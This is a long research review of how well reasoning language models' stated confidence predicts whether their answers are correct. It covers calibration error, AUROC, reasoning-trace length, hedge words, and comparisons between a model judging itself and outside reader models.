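A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be badly overconfident. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%. On NonambigQA, where about half of its answers were wrong, its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than four times as high as on TriviaQA.

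In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, four commercial reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Their calibration looked good on older, easier benchmarks but poor on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on which every model scored below 40%.

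Across the five benchmarks, Gemini's ECE rose almost exactly in line with its error rate, as it would if the model gave much the same high confidence everywhere. If it always said 90%, its ECE on any benchmark with lower accuracy would be 90% minus that accuracy. The question-based explanation therefore fits Gemini's averages well. Claude's accuracy and ECE were less closely related (correlation −0.69), so its confidence may have adapted more to what it was answering.

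Mei and colleagues then ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. They write in their abstract that the models became more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but calibration improved on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more. More deliberation seems to help calibration when it leads to more correct answers, but when a model lacks the relevant fact, further reasoning may only make its guess look better supported.

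The clearest sign that more reasoning can raise confidence even when answers remain wrong comes from questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals average confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. This selection exaggerates the harm from extra reasoning because it leaves out every question that extra reasoning fixed. Mei and colleagues mention a similar finding that people given more time became surer of their answers, even when the answers stayed the same.

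#### Having a model re-examine its reasoning

Mei and colleagues also gave each model's reasoning and answer to the same model in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one example, a model had dated a commission by the artist Jasper Johns to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. In the new session, the model noted that the reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses and lowered the figure to 20%.

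The effect of re-examination depended heavily on the instructions. A neutral request to assess the reasoning slightly increased the average expected calibration error (ECE), while a request to find flaws reduced it. o3-mini had answered a chemistry question incorrectly with 95% confidence. It gave 95% again after the neutral request and 75% after the request to find flaws. Claude had answered the same question incorrectly with 90% confidence, and its confidence rose to 95% whatever the instructions. Overall, re-examination improved the calibration of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident.

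This is weaker evidence for self-reading than it may seem. Asking a model to find flaws tends to lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and lower confidence improves the ECE of any overconfident model. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but not AUROC, so we can't tell whether the second session was better at identifying wrong answers. The text it read may also have differed from the original trace, because where a company's interface didn't expose the trace, the researchers asked the model to include its reasoning in the response and used that account instead.

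#### Factual questions and differences between subjects

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that training on reasoning traces improved stated confidence on reasoning-heavy tasks, and that reinforcement learning improved it further. But on factual benchmarks, reasoning models answered "I don't know" much less often. Zeng and colleagues take this as a sign that small models lose some awareness of what they don't know.

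This can be consistent with the good results on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, because a model that declines fewer questions can still keep its confidence accurate by giving low confidence to its guesses. Model size may also matter. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size, and their main comparisons used 32-billion-parameter models.

Newer results from Del and colleagues, for three mid-sized open reasoning models, show that stated confidence is much more useful in some subjects than in others. With a single attempt per question, it had an AUROC of 0.792 on engineering questions, 0.687 on school-level maths problems and 0.574 on law, which is barely better than chance.

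#### Inflated answer probabilities

Reasoning makes the probability of the answer's tokens a less reliable indicator of correctness, and it affects stated confidence less. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text, answer maths questions about pictures with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the rank correlation between the answer's probability and its correctness fell from 0.284 to 0.170. The more often a reasoning trace mentioned the final answer, the more probable that answer became, even when it was wrong.

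P(True), the probability the model assigns to "yes" when judging whether its own answer is correct, gave mixed results. Its correlation with correctness rose from 0.286 to 0.411 on the maths questions but fell from 0.377 to 0.151 when the model had to identify breeds of cats and dogs. A version of the model with reasoning training got 80.3% of the maths questions right, but its P(True) correlated with correctness at only 0.174. P(True) was also almost unrelated to how often the trace mentioned the answer. However, Welch and colleagues list only the question, the image and the answer as the context for this judgement, so the model may not have seen the trace.

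These results don't measure stated confidence, but they make one simple form of internal access unlikely to work well. If a reasoning model just converted the probability of its answer into words, it would be very confident in almost every answer it reached by reasoning, including wrong ones.

### Trace length as a signal

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, treated a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence, a measure that requires counting tokens but not understanding the trace. They tested six reasoning models from the Qwen2.5 family on ten datasets, with three ways of asking for confidence. For every model, the AUROC for predicting correctness from trace length was, on average, within about 0.03 of the AUROC for stated confidence. Trace length worked about as well when the prompt didn't mention confidence, but in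 the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, length was a poor predictor of correctness.

A reasoning model's stated confidence is therefore not much better, on average, at separating correct answers from incorrect ones than a count that requires no understanding of the subject. An AUROC of 0.75 or 0.80 doesn't by itself show self-knowledge, because anyone who has the trace can come close to it.

Stated confidence and trace length don't contain exactly the same information, though. Devic and colleagues put both on a common scale and added them. For the four larger models, the sum predicted correctness better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. Even among answers with the same stated confidence, those with shorter traces were more often correct. If the models infer their confidence from the trace, they don't use all the information in it. This is evidence against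 perfect self-reading, but a model could still read its own trace imperfectly.

Counting certain words predicts whether an answer is correct about as well as trace length does. Devic and colleagues looked for "forking tokens", such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", where the network's next-token probabilities are widely spread and the text could easily have gone another way. For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, a count of the 50 most uncertain tokens had an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for trace length. On TriviaQA, counting only the word "maybe" gave 0.814, though the researchers chose the best word for each dataset after seeing the results, which inflates that figure a little. The probability of the generated sequence averaged 0.744, so for this model, access to the network's output probabilities added very little to what a reader could get by counting words.

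Question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain why answer length predicts correctness. Hard questions need longer answers and also cause more errors, so length might only measure difficulty. But when Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 maths questions by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, both length and stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. These levels are coarse, however, and questions within one level can differ in how hard they are for a particular model.

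Trace length can become a better signal of correctness without the length bias in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models. GRPO divides the training signal for each response by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO and with a variant that drops this division. The AUROC for predicting correctness from trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant.

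In the same experiment, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 with the variant. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always improve stated confidence, although this model was small and its training was short.

Zeng and colleagues found that models were more confident when they wrote shorter or less elaborate reasoning, and Welch and colleagues also found lower confidence with longer traces. Mei and colleagues, however, found that higher reasoning effort raised confidence in wrong answers. These findings are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Across questions, a long trace often means that the model had difficulty. When the question stays the same and the model has more room to reason, the extra text may add arguments for the answer it was already likely to give.

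### What a calibration gain leaves open

All three explanations can account for better calibration after longer traces. If a model reads its own text, a trace that mentions Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway gives it more information than one that names Denmark immediately. If it relies on internal states, each token of the trace adds another pass through the network, and the final hidden states may contain a better estimate than the text shows. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) raises the related question of whether a model can express its uncertainty directly or needs a reasoning budget to explore possible answers in text first.

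The question-based explanation can also account for some effects of the trace, which could give the model time to work out what kind of question it faces and choose a confidence figure that suits such questions. The results from edited traces are harder to explain this way, because the confidence changed while the question stayed the same.

But much of R1-Distill's ability to rank its answers doesn't require a trace. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.689 with no trace and 0.782 with the full one. Chance is 0.5, so about two thirds of the advantage over chance was present before any reasoning. On NonambigQA, the share was a little under half. This part can't come from reading a trace. It may come from the type of question, or from hidden states that reflect how well the model has learned the particular fact.

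Benchmarks can't easily separate these possibilities because they mostly compare answers to different questions, some of which look harder than others. Comparing repeated attempts at the same question would remove that cue, but the wrong attempts could still have visibly weaker reasoning in their traces. Testing whether the model knows more than its trace shows requires a different model to judge the same answers from the same traces. The re-examination experiment by Mei and colleagues lacks this comparison because the same model wrote and read the traces.

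## Comparing the model with an outside reader of its reasoning

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, read the reasoning traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model from the Danish example. From the traces alone, GPT-4o-mini separated R1-Distill's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for R1-Distill's own stated confidence. They conclude that R1-Distill has no internal confidence it can access directly and has to work out its uncertainty in text.

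This is the most direct evidence for self-reading so far, but the experiment is small, and the reader's score doesn't measure quite the same thing as the model's.

### Forcing the model to reason

R1-Distill is regularly overconfident when it gives an answer and then a confidence without long reasoning before either. Semantic entropy, computed from many sampled answers to the same question, remains reliable. Podolak and Verma suspect that the difference comes from compute. Many samples show which other answers the model might have given and how often, while a model that answers immediately has produced only one answer.

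If this is right, a long trace should improve stated confidence in the same way, because the model can bring up the alternatives one after another before it answers. Podolak and Verma tested this on 270 questions by forcing R1-Distill to reason up to a set budget. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning and 0.80 or more with long reasoning. The improvement also appeared on simple factual questions, which normally need no reasoning.

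The reliability of semantic entropy counts against a strict reading of their conclusion. Sampling only reveals probabilities that the network already assigns to its possible answers, so the uncertainty must be in the network even when the stated confidence doesn't express it. The budget experiment shows that R1-Distill makes poor use of this uncertainty when it has to state a figure immediately. Like other gains from longer traces, the improvement doesn't by itself show whether the final figure comes from the text.

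### What the reader's score measures

GPT-4o-mini read the trace and guessed, from a list of candidates, which answer R1-Distill would give. It didn't estimate how likely R1-Distill was to be correct. Podolak and Verma used the entropy of this guess as the reader's uncertainty. If the reader of the Danish trace gives Denmark a probability of 0.9 and Sweden 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If the trace is less conclusive and the reader gives three countries 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03.

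The score therefore measures how clearly a trace settles on one answer. This is close to the readiness to commit that Kumaran found in stated confidence, which may be why the two scores perform so similarly. Kumaran also argues that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over the whole trace rather than concentrated at the answer, which helps a reader who sees the full trace.

A trace that settles firmly on a wrong answer gets a low entropy even if its argument is weak. A reader who also judged the argument might therefore do better than 0.841, and perhaps better than R1-Distill itself. However, the list of candidates may have helped GPT-4o-mini, because the instructions required the list to include the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini saw that answer even if R1-Distill had never considered it, and R1-Distill had no such hint when it stated its confidence.

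### How close the two scores are

With 270 questions, a difference of 0.01 in AUROC means very little. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC $A$, with $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong answers, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

For $A = 0.85$ and an even split of 135 correct and 135 wrong answers, this gives 0.024. The ± figures that Podolak and Verma report describe variation between repeated runs and leave out the error from sampling these 270 questions rather than others.

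Both scores cover the same questions, so part of their error cancels in the difference. If the errors of the two AUROCs correlate at about 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of about 0.024, and the 95% interval for R1-Distill's advantage runs from roughly −0.04 to +0.06. In the earlier invented example, where ten of forty unsure cases left no "wait" in the trace, the model's private information added 0.06. The experiment can't rule out an advantage of that size or a slight advantage for the reader, so a decisive test would need many more questions.

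The two scores also ranked individual answers differently, despite their similar AUROCs. Their rank correlation was 0.57, so they share about a third of the variance in their ranks (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

Even the shared third looks less impressive once we consider that both scores predict correctness. Suppose they had nothing else in common, so that among correct answers, or among wrong ones, they were unrelated. If half the answers are correct, their rank correlation would be

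$$12 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot (0.851 - 0.5)(0.841 - 0.5) \approx 0.36.$$

A correlation of 0.57 is clearly higher, so the reader picks up something that also affects R1-Distill's confidence. But the reader is far from reconstructing that confidence.

We can't count the unshared two thirds as private information either. Some of it will be noise, since R1-Distill might state a different figure if it answered again, and some will come from comparing a percentage with an entropy. It would help to measure how well R1-Distill's stated confidence correlates across two runs. If that correlation were only 0.6, the reader would predict the model's confidence almost as well as a second run would. A more useful check would compare answers with the same reader entropy. If those with higher stated confidence are more often correct, R1-Distill's confidence contains something that this reader missed.

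Stated confidence without any reasoning was still somewhat informative on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.56 overall. The model had no reasoning to read, as in Yoon and colleagues' TriviaQA result for the same model without a trace. The type of question may explain some or all of this, but the result doesn't support the claim that nothing is accessible before reasoning. *Read Your Own Mind* concludes in its published abstract, from November 2025, that stated confidence is trustworthy only after the model has explored possible answers. That abstract leaves out the reader comparison mentioned in the preprint's abstract.

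### Word counts and the opinions of other models

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, used much cruder outside readers. They define individuated metacognition as a model's ability to judge whether it can answer a particular question without answering it. The judgment must also reflect that model's own abilities beyond what a signal shared by all models explains. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, contract law, mathematics and scientific programming. Each model gave a brief explanation and then answered yes or no.

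For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting picked a model with typical accuracy and confidence (two for SQuAD, a set of general knowledge questions) and asked it 20 times per question whether it could answer. They took the share of "yes" replies as the model's own judgement and compared it with the average judgement of all models and with classifiers without subject knowledge. The classifiers were logistic regressions on simple features, such as the number of words, digits and hedges. One used only the question, another used the question and the model's explanation of its confidence, and a third used the question and the model's attempt at an answer. The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting whether the model's answer was correct.

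| Benchmark | Model | Own judgement | Average of all models | Question only | Question and confidence explanation | Question and answer attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
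| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

In four of the seven rows, a classifier that counted features of the question and the explanation predicted correctness better than the judgement the model drew from the same explanation. Moran and Whiting trained the classifier on answers already marked right or wrong, so it could learn, for instance, that long explanations tend to precede wrong answers. The model had no such record, which is a disadvantage unrelated to access to its internal states. As with trace length, the text contains useful information that the model doesn't use, but this doesn't show where the model's judgement came from.

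The classifier that used the answer attempt did much better than the model on SciCode, but the comparison is unequal because the model gave its judgement before it had written any answer. Moran and Whiting also class none of the models in the table as reasoning-trained, so the explanations are much shorter than a reasoning model's trace.

#### Whether one model knows itself better than another does

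The average of all models beat the model's own judgement in every row except MMLU-Pro, where they tied. This could happen even if the model has access to private information that the others lack, because averaging over many models smooths out their individual mistakes, while 20 runs of one model repeat the same mistakes.

Moran and Whiting therefore also compared the models in pairs. If each model's confidence reflects its own abilities, model A should do better than model B on the questions that A says it can answer and B says it can't, and worse on those where the claims are reversed. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if they always match. The mean was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. Even these small values disappeared when Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar overall accuracy,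 because if a weak model often says "no" and a strong one often says "yes", their differences in confidence and performance will match to some extent even if neither can predict which particular questions it will get right.

The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the mean τ was 0.072 and remained about as high among equally accurate models. Almost all of this effect came from pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary one, for which the median τ was 0.129. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and reported how that went. Between two reasoning models, differences in confidence were not significantly related to differences in performance.

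Moran and Whiting treat this as a shortcut because they are looking for self-knowledge that doesn't require doing the task. A reasoning model that states its confidence after a trace has already done the task, so their results apply to it only indirectly. But the results do support the question-based explanation for confidence stated before the task. On SQuAD, the shared signal in the models' confidence had a correlation of 0.591 with the shared signal in their performance. On questions where the models disagreed in both confidence and performance, the correlation dropped to 0.230. The models seem to agree on which questions look hard, and this shared judgment predicts performance best on questions that nearly all of them get right or nearly all get wrong.

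#### Hedges and length

A classifier that counts hedges may be measuring length, since a longer text has room for more of them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in the output of Qwen3-8B on 500 maths problems. The count predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.807, but controlling for output length lowered this to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. On these problems, then, the hedge count predicted correctness only because it was correlated with length.

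Results in the same work conflict with Devic and colleagues' conclusion that length becomes informative only through reasoning training. Across eight models, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. It became less reliable for all eight on questions from other domains. An outside reader who relies on length may therefore match the model on one benchmark and do much worse on another.

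Some evidence suggests that the wording of the reasoning trace can still help predict correctness beyond the model's stated confidence. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) combines stated confidence with the ratio of hedging to verifying expressions in the trace. Over 21 runs, the combination predicted correctness significantly better than stated confidence alone and had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy. It worked poorly for Gemini, whose interface returns only a compressed summary of the reasoning, so the ratio hardly varied between answers.

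### Guessing the temperature behind a sentence

Song and colleagues compared models with outside readers on a simpler task, where knowing history or mathematics can't help the reader. Four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They also varied the subject (elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from a video game) and asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence.

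The models' answers followed the style of the sentence they had written. After a crazy sentence they nearly always answered "high", even at a low temperature, and after a factual one they nearly always answered "low". Three of the four models also answered "high" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants.

Song and colleagues then took the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and compared three judges: the model that had just written the sentence, the same model given the prompt and sentence afresh, and a different model given the same prompt and sentence. No judge did better than chance, and the writers were no more accurate than the other models.

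The comparison with the same model in a new conversation separates two things that "self" can mean. If having written the text matters, the writer should outperform its copy, and if having the same weights matters, the copy should outperform a different model. Neither happened here, but a tie at chance level is a much weaker result than the tie between R1-Distill and GPT-4o-mini. As Comșa and Shanahan point out, the network never receives its temperature, so there was nothing for it to access, and a reader could evidently learn very little about the temperature from the sentences. With confidence, both the model and the reader do far better than chance, which needs explaining.

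### When the reader knows the answer

One reason is that the reader may know the subject. Someone who knows that the Order of the Elephant is Danish can approve the answer "Denmark" without looking at the trace. Suppose a reader ignores every trace but happens to know the answer to 44% of the questions, whether or not the model got them right. It gives the model's answer a confidence of 100% or 0% on those and 50% on the rest. Its AUROC is

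$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.44)^2 \approx 0.84.$$

This matches GPT-4o-mini's score without using any information about the model's uncertainty. Podolak and Verma avoided most of this problem by having the reader predict R1-Distill's answer rather than whether that answer was correct, although including the correct answer on the list may have brought some of the problem back. In other experiments, the simplest safeguard is to add a second reader who sees the question and the answer but not the trace. Only the first reader's improvement over the second can come from the reasoning.

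The outside reader may also be the more capable model, which complicates the comparison. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were correct. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, as it answers 83.5% of the exam correctly and Llama 78.3%. If they had tested the predictors on only one model's answers, the results would have seemed to show either that Qwen has privileged access to itself or that Llama is at a disadvantage in judging itself.

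Testing both models on both sets of answers removes this effect. Let $S_{BA}$ be the score of model B when it judges the answers of model A. The advantage of judging oneself is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})\bigr].$$

In an invented example, A scores 0.84 on its own answers and 0.82 on B's, while B scores 0.81 on A's answers and 0.79 on its own. A scores 0.03 higher than B on both sets of answers, so the subtraction cancels this difference and the result is zero.

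Xiao and colleagues also had each model predict its own and the other's success from the question alone. With the answers hidden, Qwen's greater knowledge gave it little advantage, and the two models predicted Llama's success about equally well (77.6% accuracy for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen). Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. The similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good at identifying the questions Llama gets wrong.

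Hiding the answer also removes the hidden states that the model computes over its answer, and the internal-access explanation is mostly about those states. The control therefore solves the problem of the reader's knowledge, but it also limits the test to what a model can tell from the question.

An outside reader can also have the advantage of training on past results. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. It then ranked Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). Greater general ability can hardly explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B has about a ninth as many parameters. It had learned from thousands of marked answers which questions and phrasings tend to accompany wrong answers, and Llama's P(True) had no such training.

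### The handicap of judging one's own work

The comparisons so far gave the outside reader an unfair advantage. A model that judges itself may also have a disadvantage that hides any private information it has. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and had models check solutions from themselves, from related models and from unrelated ones. It measured how much accuracy would improve if one kept drawing solutions until the checker accepted one. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of unrelated models. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself or its own family.

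Reasoning training may explain part of this. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models' solutions, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work while solving the problem has less to gain from checking again.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them who had written each answer. All six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after the paper adjusted for how permissive each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. The adjustment for permissiveness was needed because a permissive checker accepts many wrong answers from any model, so a high rate of accepted errors doesn't prove that it favours its own.

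The crossed comparison above doesn't remove this handicap, because the handicap applies only when a model judges itself. A model could therefore have useful private information and still only tie with an outside reader. The handicap may even come from internal states. If a network has wrongly learned that the order is Swedish, the association that produced the answer "Sweden" will also make that answer seem right when the model checks it. An outside reader that learned the fact correctly, or never learned it, doesn't share that error.

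### How much there is to know about one model in particular

Outside readers will also do as well as the model itself if most of its mistakes are ones that any similar model would make. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of the variation in models' behaviour is specific to one model. The share was only about 4% for capability, meaning which subjects a model does well or badly in, but as high as 97% for the policy violations of AI agents. A failure to find self-knowledge about capability is therefore less informative, because so little of a model's capability is specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that probes on a model's own hidden states do no better than probes on another model's when the test includes all questions.

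Blandfort and Pawar found little self-knowledge even where models differ. They had models predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with the measured rates. When a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions about itself correlated with its behaviour at 0.24, compared with 0.28 for its predictions about capable AI agents in general and 0.35 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, also predicted a model's behaviour better than the model itself did when both had that model's past results (0.28 against 0.19).

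*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence that models do have self-knowledge that an outside reader lacks. It tested whether a model's explanation of an answer helps predict what the model will do in other cases, and compared each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in every model family. Some of these models had a reasoning trace that the others couldn't see, which could account for their advantage, but the Gemma 3 models showed the same advantage without one. Requiring the same answer from both models is a good control that few of the confidence experiments have. However, an explanation can reveal much more than a single percentage, so a model might know enough about itself to explain an answer in a characteristic way and still be no better than an outside reader at estimating whether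 the answer is right.

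## What a model knows about its own accuracy before it reasons

A model that states its confidence before it reasons has no chain of thought to read. If it can still tell its right answers from its wrong ones, that ability must come from the question, from the bare answer if it has already given one, or from hidden states. Confidence stated before reasoning is therefore a good test of internal access, provided we can work out how much of that ability the question and the answer explain on their own.

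A probe can show that the hidden states contain information about whether the model will be right, but we need the model's stated confidence to tell whether it can put this information into words.

### Published figures without reasoning

Published AUROC values for confidence stated without reasoning seem to disagree. Most come from the same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was told to give only a confidence grade, with no reasoning.

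| Source | Model | Questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Read Your Own Mind* | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 270, facts and maths together | 0.56 |
| *Read Your Own Mind* | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Facts only | 0.66 |
| *Read Your Own Mind* | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Maths only | 0.59 |
| Yoon and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | TriviaQA | 0.69 |
| Yoon and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | NonambigQA | 0.62 |
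| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* | Gemma 3 27B | TriviaQA | 0.71 |

Podolak and Verma's low overall figure of 0.56 comes mainly from the maths questions and from mixing them with the factual ones. They take it as a sign that the model has no information about its uncertainty before it reasons. But on factual questions alone their result is 0.66, which falls between the two that Yoon and colleagues obtained. About half of the 270 questions were factual, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05, so 0.66 is compatible with every other factual result in the table. The different confidence scales (a percentage in one experiment, ten grades in the others) don't seem to matter much here.

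The combined figure is lower than both of its parts because AUROC for the whole set also compares right answers to factual questions with wrong answers to maths questions, and vice versa. Without reasoning, R1-Distill answered 51% of the factual questions correctly but only 27% of the maths questions. If its confidence had been lower for maths answers, these mixed comparisons would have raised the overall AUROC. The published figures imply that the right answer had the higher confidence in only about half of the mixed pairs, which is chance level. R1-Distill's confidence apparently didn't reflect its lower accuracy on maths.

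This may not count against the question-based explanation, even though the type of question is easy to recognise. R1-Distill normally solves maths problems with a long trace, so a habitual confidence figure that suits its usual performance on them would be far too high for an answer it gave in about 15 tokens.

In all of these experiments, the model stated its confidence after giving its answer. The answers contained no reasoning, and those in the Gemma experiment contained no hedges either, so their wording revealed very little. But the model, like an outside reader, could still use knowledge of the subject to help judge them.

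### How much question difficulty can explain

A model can reach these scores without assessing any particular answer. Suppose it sorts questions into an easy half, where it gets a share $p$ right, and a hard half, where it gets a share $q$ right. It gives one confidence figure to every answer in the easy half and a lower one to every answer in the hard half. Its AUROC is then

$$AUROC = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p}{p+q} - \frac{1-p}{2-p-q}\right).$$

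R1-Distill answered about 70% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without a reasoning trace. If it had split them into two halves, one with 86% correct answers and the other with 54%, this formula would give 0.69, its published score. A rough estimate of which questions are obscure would be enough to produce that split.

A question may be hard for nearly every model because few texts mention the fact, or hard for one model because its training data happened to leave the fact out. Any reader can judge the general difficulty from the question's text, but only the model's own weights can reveal the specific difficulty, so detecting it would count as internal access. A single AUROC mixes the two. To separate them, researchers have to compare how well a model predicts its own accuracy with how well another model predicts it.

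### Confidence before and after solving

Comparing a model's confidence before and after it solves the same problems can show how much reasoning adds. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to solve 100 problems, which included text, code and images. The models gave a confidence between 0 and 1 before solving each problem and another with the solution. The first prompt asked for a gut feeling and forbade any calculation, derivation or partial answer.

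| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 0.60 | 0.745 | 0.132 | 0.112 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.55–0.60 | at least 0.60 | 0.541 | 0.490 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
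| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.751 | 0.829 | 0.369 | 0.455 |
| Trinity | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.584 | 0.481 |

Most of the models could rank the problems fairly well by how likely they were to solve them, before solving any. Trinity's figures mean little, because it solved only 4 of the 100 problems. For the six other models with exact values, the average AUROC was 0.71 before solving and 0.77 after. More than three quarters of the advantage over chance was therefore present before solving, a somewhat larger share than in R1-Distill's results on TriviaQA. With 100 problems, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.05, so the differences between individual models and the drop for Gemini 3 Flash could easily be noise.

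Calibration was much worse. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.15 both before and after solving the problems, and five of the nine models were less well calibrated afterward.

Differences between kinds of problems may explain part of the models' ranking ability. A prompt also can't reliably stop a model from starting to solve the problem in a hidden trace. The reasoning models that Moran and Whiting tested often did this when asked whether they could answer a question. The two figures aren't independent either, because the model saw its first figure and its stated reason for it while solving the problem.

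Cao and colleagues also trained a classifier on a model's confidence before and after solving. They chose the classifier with the best score from 134 configurations, but for most models it did only slightly better than the more accurate of the two confidence figures alone. The two figures seem to contain largely the same information.

#### Several attempts at the same problem

Repeated attempts give the strongest sign that this shared information is about the problem. In a larger experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could try the same problem up to four times and stated its confidence after each attempt. Its confidence varied much more across different problems (standard deviation 0.270) than across attempts at the same problem (median standard deviation 0.048).

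On a separate set of 100 problems, a single attempt was correct 44% of the time. Choosing the most confident of four attempts also gave 44%, although at least one of the four was correct for 53% of the problems. This is close to what we would expect under the question-based explanation, in which confidence depends on the problem and hardly at all on whether a particular attempt succeeded.

The experiment is inconclusive, though. The model saw its earlier answers and confidence figures when it tried again, which may have kept the later figures close to the earlier ones. There were also only nine problems on which a better choice could have turned a failed first attempt into a success, so a small ability to recognise the better attempt would be hard to detect.

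#### Confidence and the length of the reasoning

If a model has some idea in advance of how likely it is to fail, we might expect it to reason longer when it is unsure. Cao and colleagues compared the length of each model's reasoning on the 30% of problems where it was most confident and the 30% where it was least confident. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, but several open models wrote more.

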